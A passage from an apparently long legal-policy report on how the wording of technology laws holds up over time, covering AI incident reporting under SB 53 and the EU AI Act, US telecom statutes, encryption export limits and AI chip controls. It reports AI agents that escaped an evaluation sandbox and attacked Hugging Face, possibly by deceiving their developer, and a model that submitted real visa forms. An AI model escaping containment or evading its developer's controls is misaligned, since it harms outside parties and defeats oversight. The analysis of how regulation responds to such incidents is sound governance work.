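| What SB 53 makes reportable | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
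| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Far below the required scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

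An incident that causes no injury or enormous damage is reportable only if it meets the deception branch. This leaves a wide gap between minor and enormous damage. If a break-in cost its victims $900 million and injured nobody, the damage would not make it reportable, even if the developer had clearly lost control.

The deception branch requires more care because all its conditions must hold at once. The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear whether they used "deceptive techniques." Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have tried every available way to finish the task, and that public accounts did not show whether they had hidden their efforts. METR's later finding about the agents' motive does not settle the question, because the agents could have tried, openly or in secret, to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

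The exception for tests probably doesn't apply. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena see no sign that it was meant to draw out an attack on a real company.

They think the hardest condition to meet is that the event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Almost any gain in ability raises the risk a little, and an intrusion that injured nobody falls far short of mass casualties. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk counts against this reading. The conduct it lists as a possible route to catastrophe includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control, and the agents did both. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, within a month of the event, OpenAI also announced that a forthcoming model, Astra,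 had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Snow's conclusion was therefore sound on three branches and arguable on deception. California's legislators foresaw the ability, but their reporting rule missed the event because it depends on either a catastrophe or a finding about catastrophic risk that the developer has to make first.

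That condition undermines the purpose of reporting. The Legislature's findings in California SB 53 describe reporting as a way for the state to respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. Yet a developer may not know whether an event shows greater risk until someone investigates it, and Arnold and Llerena object that a report should produce this information instead of requiring it in advance. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) avoids the problem by including near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, in its definition alongside harmful events. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident just as California does, so the same attack would probably have fallen outside all three laws.

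The practical loss was smaller here than it might have been, because the public learned far more from voluntary disclosure than a mandatory report would have contained. SB 53 requires reports to include little more than a date, the reasons an incident qualifies and a short description, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The next company may disclose less, and Arnold and Llerena note that more open companies also draw more scrutiny than their quieter competitors.

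California has since treated the narrow definition as a fault in the law. In September 2026 Newsom ordered a review, and the recitals to *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mention agents that defeated security protocols, sometimes by working together. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review, published on 18 November, followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The review blames the problem partly on the reporting rules, which it recommends expanding, and partly on SB 53's reliance on standards that companies set for themselves. The second criticism goes further, because the state would have learned of the attack under a broader definition but only better containment could have prevented it.

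### Was it reportable in Europe?

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. The duty to report serious incidents involving systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines on 2 August 2026. *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that no law required either company to disclose anything, and wrongly claims that the European rules came into force two weeks too late.

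The definition of a serious incident is a better reason for doubt. Article 55 requires providers to report such incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The definition in Article 3 covers an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
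- serious harm to property or the environment

Unauthorised access to a company's computers is not on the list. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. The breach might count if the agents obtained personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, or if it damaged Hugging Face's systems seriously enough to count as harm to property. Both depend on facts that were unclear in July. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report.

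By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the attack was reportable, but they share the concern that similar events may not be. The text of the Act gives at least two grounds for this concern.

One gap in the EU AI Act concerns unreleased models. The Act generally attaches a provider's duties to models placed on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before then. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 narrow this gap by treating everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, so a stronger unreleased version can share the duties of a version already on the market. If OpenAI's unreleased agent model came from the same run as a model on the market, OpenAI had a weak case for staying silent about the escape. But if the next agent to escape uses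 a model from an entirely new run, its developer could argue that no duty exists yet, and whether the authorities hear of the escape would then depend on how the developer trained the model.

The other ground is the definition of harm. The Commission supports its rules for general-purpose models with a code of practice, also published in July 2025, which OpenAI signed. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, which fits the Hugging Face attack much better than anything on the Act's own list. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers serious incidents in more detail and aims to create an early warning system, but it concerns high-risk AI systems, which have their own reporting article. It may influence how people read the shared definition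 without deciding a case about a general-purpose model.

Later events suggest that the doubts matter in practice. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case, in which an Anthropic model was meant to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August 2026. None went through, and the State Department said that its systems were never compromised. This incident is hard to fit into any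 of the European categories of harm or California's four branches, yet a regulator could learn from it that models under test are acting on live websites. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by late November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents.

### What general law could reach

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), the state claims that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. Such a claim concerns how carefully the company behaved, so the state does not have to show 50 casualties or prove that a model was deceptive.

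Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes an investigation that had opened by early September. Bonta said then that his office was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, which suggests where the state's powers might lie. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company also agreed to binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. That agreement could cover conduct inside the company before a product launch, which most consumer law does not, but it binds only OpenAI.

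Hacking laws fit this case less well than the facts suggest. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally gain access to a computer without authorisation. The agents' entry into Hugging Face is the kind of harm hacking laws were written to address, but no one at OpenAI appears to have intended it. Negligence fits better because it depends on whether a careful developer would have foreseen the escape and contained the agents. OpenAI can argue that it did isolate them and that they used a flaw nobody knew about. The state can reply that the company was deliberately measuring the ability to find and exploit such flaws, with its usual filters turned off.

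California has therefore been able to bring a case under general law over an event that its AI-specific law, SB 53, did not require anyone to report, though a court has yet to decide whether OpenAI is liable. The state drew on facts that OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had made public. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet in July, the attorney general might have had no reason to investigate, because SB 53's reporting duty, though created for such situations, did not apply.

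## What does telecommunications law show?

AI laws are too recent for anyone to know how well their wording will fit later technology. Telecommunications laws are old enough, and courts have had to apply several of them to equipment and services that appeared long after legislators wrote the definitions. Three American statutes and one European framework have had quite different results.

### Autodialers and artificial voices

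Around 1990, American telemarketers used machines that generated telephone numbers, at random or in sequence, and dialled them. The machines rang emergency lines and mobile phones, and most mobile owners then paid for incoming calls. They could also occupy every line of a business whose numbers ran in sequence. Congress responded with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which bans autodialled calls to such numbers without consent. Recipients can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

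The Act defines an autodialer by both what it does and how it does it. An autodialer must have the "capacity" to dial numbers and to store or produce them "using a random or sequential number generator". Companies that keep their customers' numbers in a database can call them without a generator.

Noah Duguid had never had a Facebook account, but in 2014 Facebook started texting him warnings that someone had tried to log in to one. He may have been given a number that once belonged to a Facebook user. He couldn't make the messages stop, so he sued. Facebook's system sent the texts automatically to stored numbers. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applied to "store" as well as to "produce". It held that it did, partly because a comma separates the phrase from both verbs. All nine justices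 agreed that Facebook's system was not an autodialer.

Duguid had argued that number generators were a "senescent technology" and that the test should be whether equipment can dial without human intervention. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that his quarrel was with Congress. It added that, on his reading, almost every modern mobile phone would be an autodialer, because phones store numbers and dial them. Someone who set up an automatic reply to text messages might then owe damages. The word "capacity" had already raised a similar problem. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) read it to include functions that a device could gain from new software. A federal appeals court rejected that reading in 2018 because any smartphone can gain functions by downloading an app.

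By 2021 the definition was wrong on either reading, because the narrow one excludes mass texting to a list of numbers and the broad one includes ordinary phone owners. The narrow reading still fits the problem of machines that ring emergency lines by chance, but it does little about the wider nuisance that also worried Congress.

The same part of the Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and this phrase has lasted much better. In January 2024 some New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary. Within weeks the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the phrase covers AI-generated voices. The Act defines neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded". The agency reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because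 no person is speaking the words, and it refused to exempt software that companies present as the equivalent of a live agent. No commenter on the question opposed this reading.

A court applying the autodialer definition has to know how a machine chose or stored a number, which the person who answers the phone cannot observe. The voice rule requires the court to know only whether a person was speaking, which is also much closer to what people disliked about the calls. The 2021 opinion notes in a footnote that the voice rule applies whatever technology the caller uses. The list of techniques in the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act had the same weakness as the autodialer definition, because it also depended on how a product worked inside.

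The drafters were also lucky to have included the word "artificial" alongside "prerecorded". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), a commentary for lawyers, concedes that a company could plausibly argue that software composing its answers during a call is not "prerecorded". If Congress had written only "prerecorded", conversational AI might now be exempt. But speech synthesisers were already on sale in the 1980s, so the drafters could think of a voice that nobody had recorded without foreseeing AI.

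The phrase has limits. The FCC's reasoning may not apply when a caller speaks through software that changes their voice to someone else's, because a person is speaking. *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback* (Backman and Taub, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that the rule covers only calls that begin with such a voice. A company might therefore try opening with a human greeting and then switching to a machine. The Act protects people from calls they didn't agree to, whereas the special danger of voice cloning is deception. When the FCC fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million in September 2024, it used a different law, one against falsifying caller ID.

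### How much the regulator's reading now counts

Until 2025, the FCC's ruling on AI voices would have bound trial judges in much of the United States. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) lists seven federal appeals courts that had treated the agency's readings of the TCPA as binding. The Supreme Court ended this practice by six votes to three in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson on 20 June 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, trial judges in civil enforcement cases must now interpret the statute for themselves, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect".

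The case arose from another ageing definition. The Act restricts advertisements faxed to a "telephone facsimile machine", but many people now receive faxes through a website. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court rules Hobbs Act does not bind district courts* (2025) explains that the FCC had found that the Act does not prohibit junk faxes received only through an online service. The question was whether a trial judge had to accept that finding.

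Judges can therefore now reject the FCC's ruling on AI voices. TCPAWorld thinks they will accept it, because nobody can seriously argue that a technology called artificial intelligence is not artificial. The conclusion is probably right, but the name of a technology is a weak reason for it. The FCC's own reason, that no person is speaking, is better because it doesn't depend on what the technology is called.

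Whether people can sue over unwanted text messages can now depend on the judge. On 14 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that they cannot do so under the part of the Act that deals with do-not-call lists. Steptoe's *Seventh Circuit Issues First-in-the-Nation Appellate Court Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. That part lets someone sue after receiving more than one "telephone call" in a year. When Congress passed the Act in 1991, a telephone call meant communication by sound, and the first text message was not sent until 1992. Congress also used a broader expression, "telephone call or message", elsewhere in the Act.

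In the January case about recorded voices, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit treated a text as a call. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), it read "call" in a neighbouring provision to mean an attempt to communicate by telephone. Steptoe objects that the court did not need to decide this point. Both courts claimed to follow the statute's ordinary meaning, but the Ninth Circuit considered the purpose of a call, while the other court considered what calls were like in 1991.

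The voice rule should survive either approach, because an artificial voice was a familiar idea in 1991. In August 2024 the FCC nevertheless proposed to define "AI-generated calls" separately and to require callers to disclose that they use them. A separate category would let the FCC require disclosure even where the person has consented to the call. If the definition lists today's techniques, though, it could fail to cover later ones, as the number generator definition did.

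### Email older than 180 days

In 1986, five years before the TCPA, Congress passed the Stored Communications Act, which set rules for when the police can read email. To read a message that a provider has held in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less, investigators need a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. For anything older, they can use a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, or a court order with a lower standard of proof than a warrant. If they use either, they must notify the customer, but they can often delay the notice.

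This made some sense for the email of 1986. A subscriber dialled in and downloaded new messages to a home or work computer, and the provider usually deleted its copy because storage was expensive. A message still on the provider's machine after six months looked abandoned. The House of Representatives' report on the bill compared such a message to a business record in the hands of a third party.

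In April 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free storage and told users they would never need to delete a message. People began to keep years of correspondence on a provider's computers, often with no copy anywhere else. Under the 1986 rule, most of that archive had the weaker protection. Congress had written the law as though the real storage limits of 1986 would last, which is a different mistake from imagining a capability that computers lacked.

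The courts corrected most of this by applying the Constitution. In United States v. Warshak, investigators looking into a herbal supplement company had obtained about 27,000 of its owner's emails from an internet provider, first with a subpoena and then with a court order. In December 2010 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that people have the same reasonable expectation of privacy in email as in letters and phone calls. It ruled that the government therefore needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of emails, and that the 1986 Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it allows otherwise. The court still let prosecutors use the emails because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

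Warshak binds only courts in those four states, but large email providers began insisting on warrants everywhere. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled basis for treating messages older than 180 days differently from newer ones. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require a warrant regardless of a message's age, and passed the bill again in 2017, but the Senate passed neither version. The 180-day line is still in section 2703 of the federal criminal code, so anyone who reads only the statute will misunderstand how investigators obtain email.

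The constitutional remedy also does nothing about private snooping. The Act makes it an offence to break into an account and read a message in electronic storage, which it defines as temporary storage during transmission or storage "for purposes of backup protection". In Jennings v. Jennings (2012), a woman guessed the answers to the security questions on a relative's Yahoo account and read his emails. South Carolina's highest court held that the federal Act did not cover this. According to the lead opinion, the messages he had opened and left on Yahoo's computers were not backups because no other copy existed. The drafters had assumed that people would keep their own copies, so the law protected backups but not opened emails stored only with the provider.

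### Telecommunications service or information service

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes telecommunications services from information services. Telecommunications means carrying information that the user chooses, between points the user chooses, "without change in the form or content of the information as sent and received". A company that offers this to the public for a fee provides a telecommunications service and is a common carrier, which must serve everyone on just and reasonable terms. An information service offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information" over telecommunications, and the FCC has much less power over it.

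In 1996 the division matched what people bought. A household paid a telephone company for the line and a separate company, such as America Online, for email and news. With broadband, a cable company supplies the line along with services that help find and fetch web pages, such as the directory that translates a site's name into a numerical address. The definitions do not specify how to classify a single product that does both.

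Broadband's legal classification became more important with the argument over net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not block, slow or favour particular traffic. In 2014 a court ruled that the FCC could not impose duties resembling a common carrier's on an information service. After that, whether the FCC could adopt strong net neutrality rules depended largely on how it classified broadband. The agency changed the classification each time control of the White House moved to the other party.

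| FCC decision | How it classified broadband | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | An appeals court upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | The same court largely upheld it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | The Sixth Circuit struck it down in January 2025 |

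In National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X (2005), six justices found it unclear whether a cable company "offers" transmission when it sells an integrated internet service. Under a doctrine called Chevron, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so the FCC won. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that a pizzeria that brings pizzas to people's homes offers delivery, even if it insists that it sells only pizza.

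Under Chevron, the agency could win in court with opposite answers at different times, and for twenty years nobody could rely on the current one. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in June 2024, leaving courts to choose the best reading of the statute themselves. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit held that broadband is an information service because it gives users the capability to retrieve information from elsewhere on the internet.

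That brings stability, but it fixes an answer that the 1996 Congress may never have considered. The court's reasoning could also apply to telephone lines, which let people retrieve information from elsewhere, for example by ringing a recorded weather forecast. The court therefore had to distinguish traditional calls from broadband. Congress could end the argument by writing a rule specifically for broadband, but it has considered bills for about two decades and passed none.

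The 1996 definition of a telecommunications service applies "regardless of the facilities used" and doesn't mention copper or cable. It is much more technology-neutral than the definition of an autodialer. The trouble came from the assumption that carrying information and helping people find it would remain separate businesses.

### Europe's neutral framework

The European Union opened its telephone markets to full competition in 1998, then set out to write a law that would still work as telephones, television and computing merged. In *Future-Proof Regulation against the Test of Time* (2022), Ibáñez Colomo, a law professor at the London School of Economics, assesses how well it did.

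The EU's 2002 framework made technological neutrality an explicit principle. It required national regulators to take the "utmost account" of the desirability of neutral rules, and replaced "telecommunications" with "electronic communications". It defined a network as anything that conveys signals by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic means, and a service as one that consists "wholly or mainly" in conveying them. It left content, such as television programmes, to other laws.

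The second part of the design, which mattered at least as much, gave regulators objectives and a procedure instead of listing companies' duties. A regulator could act only where a firm had significant market power, and only in a market that met three conditions: high and lasting barriers to entry, no tendency towards effective competition, and a problem that competition law alone could not solve. It then had to choose the least intrusive remedy, review the market at intervals and withdraw the remedy once competition made it unnecessary.

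According to Ibáñez Colomo, this worked. The European Commission's list of markets presumed to need regulation shrank from 18 entries in 2003 to seven in 2007, four in 2014 and two in 2020. When the old telephone monopolies replaced copper lines with fibre, the Commission rejected arguments that the new networks should be exempt, because the test was whether customers could substitute one for the other. The duty to give rivals access therefore carried over without a new law. Regulators could also lighten it, for example by dropping price controls on fibre.

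The definitions still had gaps. Services such as Skype and WhatsApp competed with phone companies but sent their signals over networks they didn't own. In June 2019 the EU's Court of Justice decided two cases under the old definition. It held that SkypeOut, which let users ring ordinary phone numbers for a fee, was an electronic communications service, because Skype had taken responsibility to its customers for conveying the call. It held that Gmail was not, because internet providers did most of the conveying. The legislature had already agreed on a new definition in a 2018 code, which added "interpersonal communications services" regardless of who carries the signals. The code imposes lighter duties on those that don't use phone numbers.

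Excluding content caused a different problem. Operators attracted broadband customers with exclusive sports and films, which affected the markets the framework covered but were not covered themselves. Authorities used competition law instead, mostly by attaching conditions to mergers. Ibáñez Colomo calls this an imperfect substitute but considers both gaps relatively minor.

He thinks the greater threat came from legislators, who stopped following their own design. Regulators had found no firm with significant market power behind the high charges for using a phone abroad, so the procedure gave them no ground to act. The EU capped the charges by legislation in 2007 anyway, and in 2015 it legislated to abolish them and to require net neutrality. The 2018 code then had the Commission set the prices that operators charge each other for completing calls. Each step replaced a flexible procedure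 with a specific duty. He concludes that a law designed to last depends mainly on whether later legislatures remain committed to it, and he wonders whether designing such a law is realistic, since priorities change along with technology.

His evidence supports the first part of this better than the second. The roaming rules arose because voters disliked the charges and the framework relied on waiting for competition, not because its definitions had failed to keep up with a new technology. The American experience also makes the departure on net neutrality look better, because European legislators settled by a vote an issue that the United States spent two decades litigating as a question of definition. They may have made the framework less flexible, but companies knew which rule applied. *Ideas for the Future of European Telecommunications Regulations*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE,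 agrees that the framework has proved flexible but says it is time to ask whether it suits the industry after more than 20 years.

### What the drafters took for granted

These laws described existing machines and services fairly accurately, unlike the British doctrine on weapons that understand intent. The mistake in each was to include in its definition a fact about the industry that seemed too obvious to question. When the laws were written, telemarketers generated their numbers, email providers deleted old messages, and the company that ran the line did not sell the information. In Europe, whoever sold a conversation also carried it. Most of these facts changed because storage became cheap or because companies combined or separated their products. Dialling from a stored list was hardly new in 2014, when Facebook's texts reached Duguid.

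The laws differ most in who could fix them. Courts could override the 180-day rule because the Constitution limits government searches, but it gives nobody a right to be free of a company's text messages, so Duguid could not rely on it. The FCC could change how it classified broadband, and did so until the courts stopped it. Only the European legislature rewrote a definition that had become doubtful, and it took 16 years. Congress has not amended the number-generator definition, the 180-day rule or the two categories of service. The phrase about artificial voices has needed no amendment so far, but it is only four words long and the Act's other definitions have fared badly, so it is weak evidence that drafters can write lasting definitions on purpose.

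## What do encryption and computer export controls show?

Most of the telecommunications definitions failed because the industry changed and they no longer described it. Numerical limits can become outdated too, because although 40 bits means the same thing in any year, what a 40-bit limit achieves depends on how fast computers are, and they keep getting faster. American export controls have used such limits for encryption, computers and, since 2022, AI chips, so there is a long record of how their effects change over time.

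### Forty-bit keys

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. An eavesdropper without it can try every possible key. A key of n bits (binary digits) has 2^n possible values, so a 40-bit key is one of about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

Until 1992 American companies could export very little encryption, because the rules classed it as a weapon. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reports that on 17 July that year the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, agreed to loosen the rules. The State Department would approve programs that used the commercial ciphers RC2 or RC4 with keys of at most 40 bits. Critics quoted in Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* said such keys did not protect users adequately.

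The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, said little in public about why it chose 40 bits. The usual explanation is that its own computers could search a trillion keys quickly and hardly anyone else's could. If so, the limit suited its purpose only while the NSA had far more computing power than others.

In July 1995 a programmer, Hal Finney, posted a recording of an encrypted session from Netscape's web browser and challenged people to read it. Two groups succeeded at almost the same time. Damien Doligez's announcement, *SSL challenge -- broken* (1995), describes how one search, run on machines at three French institutions, found the key after trying slightly more than half of the possible keys. Richard Clayton, who keeps a list of such searches at Cambridge University, puts the French search's average speed at 850,000 keys a second. *Netscape 40-bit cracking.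 The new computing benchmark?* (Weld Pond, 1995) relays a trade press report that a small Massachusetts company did the same that December with a single computer. The company estimated the cost at $584 per session, while Netscape had said it would be at least $10,000.

| Date | Key length | Machines | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
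| December 1995 | 40 bits | One computer costing $83,000 | $584 per session |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 university workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Thousands of volunteers' computers | Several months |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |

A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. At the speed of the French search, finding a 56-bit key would have taken about 1,400 years. Three years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine it had built for the task.

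The government raised its limit on key length too slowly to keep up. In *On 40-bit encryption*, Trei, who took part in the searches, remembers officials raising the limit to 56 bits within months of the first search, and Bao (2014) corrects him, explaining that from 1997 companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to add "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain keys, by the end of 1998. The government dropped that condition in 1999, after the foundation's machine had made 56 bits look weak. In January 2000 it largely abandoned limits on key length and let companies export mass-market products with keys of any size to most countries after a single review.

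Some of the damage came much later. The 1992 agreement also limited RSA keys to 512 bits. Browsers and websites use RSA to agree on a secret key, and an attacker can break it by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every key. *Thoughts on 15 day CJ crypto* (1994), a message to a cryptography mailing list, pointed out that an eavesdropper needed to break only one of the two ciphers, but said nobody thought 512-bit RSA could be cracked in real time.

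After 2000, many programs kept their weak "export" modes so that they could still connect to old software. In March 2015, researchers in France and at Microsoft announced an attack called FREAK, which let someone positioned between a browser and a website make both use the 512-bit mode. Factoring a 512-bit key then took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so factoring it once could expose many connections. The NSA's public website was among those at risk. Two months later, another team published Logjam, a similar attack on a different export mode. The export limit was meant to weaken encryption abroad, but fifteen years after its repeal it was endangering Americans, because changing the regulation had not removed the old modes from software.

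### Speed limits on computers

The US government also limited the speed of the computers that companies could export, to make it harder for other countries to design nuclear weapons and missiles. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from a machine's specifications instead of timing the machine at work.

The Commerce Department's export office kept raising the limits. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994) redefined "supercomputer". It then raised the limit three times for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included Russia, China, India and Israel, in *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and in two rules titled *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (March 2000; October 2000). The October rule put into the regulations a limit that the president had announced in August. A much larger increase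 followed in 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), as the office was by then called.

| Date | Change in MTOPS | What the limit governed |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 195 to 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| August 1999 | 7,000 to 12,300 | Civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China |
| March 2000 | 12,300 to 20,000 | The same buyers |
| August 2000 | 20,000 to 28,000 | The same buyers |
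| December 2003 | 28,000 to 190,000 | Exports to anywhere not under embargo or sanctions |

For military buyers in the same countries, the limit was lower, at 2,000 MTOPS. A home computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, passed it in the summer of 1999. TechJunkie rates the 450 MHz version at 2,775 MTOPS. Steve Jobs announced that the government classed the computer as a supercomputer and prohibited Apple from exporting it to more than 50 countries. Apple's advertising added that Pentium PCs were "harmless", according to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*.

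Jobs was exaggerating. The civilian limit was already far above the G4's rating, although a 1997 law made exporters notify the government before they sold anything faster than 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. Before the G4 went on sale, the administration had announced that it would raise the military limit to 6,500 MTOPS. But Congress had reserved about six months to review such changes, so the increase did not take effect until early 2000, according to the Arms Control Association. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) told Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the military limit of 1999.

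Clustering, like faster home computers, undermined the limit. The limit applied to one machine at a time, but by the 1990s commercial users were commonly linking ordinary computers into clusters that worked as one. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed the increase to 28,000 MTOPS in 2000 and found the controls ineffective for this reason.

The limit was also only loosely connected to the danger. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion requires closely guarded data from real tests as well as a fast computer. When the executive branch raised the limit, it argued that other countries already sold comparable machines. Members of Congress complained that it hadn't clearly assessed what this meant for national security. Their complaint was fair, since a 10,000-MTOPS computer was as useful to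 a weapons designer in 2000 as in 1998. The government raised the limit because it could no longer stop people from buying such machines.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a formula agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. The new measure, weighted teraflops, counts trillions of high-precision calculations per second and gives some types of processor more weight than others. It described scientific computers better, but regulators kept raising the limit. They had raised it from 0.75 to 29 by the early 2020s and were due to raise it to 70.

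### AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of chips that could train advanced AI models. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that met two conditions. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), and have a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and its 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second gave it a score of 4,992.

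Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if both its processing speed and its connection speed reached the thresholds, so Nvidia could slow the connection and leave the A100's processing speed unchanged. The Express Tribune quotes Nvidia as saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be reprogrammed to exceed the limit. Nvidia took the same approach with a faster chip, the H800, according to Fortune (2023).

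A year later the bureau wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as those inside them. It dropped the data-rate criterion, so a processing score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, including for the A800. The bureau also added a second test based on performance density, which the Compute Law Blog explains as the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. Without this test, a buyer could wire together three such chips to match one that scored 4,800, much as clusters of ordinary computers had made the MTOPS limit ineffective.

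The 2023 rule also made some allowance for consumer products that, like the Power Mac, were fast enough to fall under export controls. It exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if they scored below 4,800. Such chips at or above that score, including those for gaming, could go to China if the exporter notified the bureau in advance and it did not object.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began. The H20 was slow at calculation but had large, fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference, when a trained model answers questions. The bureau had designed its score around training, just as developers were starting to get more of their gains from inference compute. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 anyway.

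In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider memory as well. Its default had been to refuse licences for advanced chips going to China, but it would now judge applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates that the H200 scores 15,832 and the MI325X scores 20,800, only 1% under the limit. The government seems to have set this limit to fit the chips it wanted to allow, whereas Nvidia had designed the A800 to fit an earlier limit.

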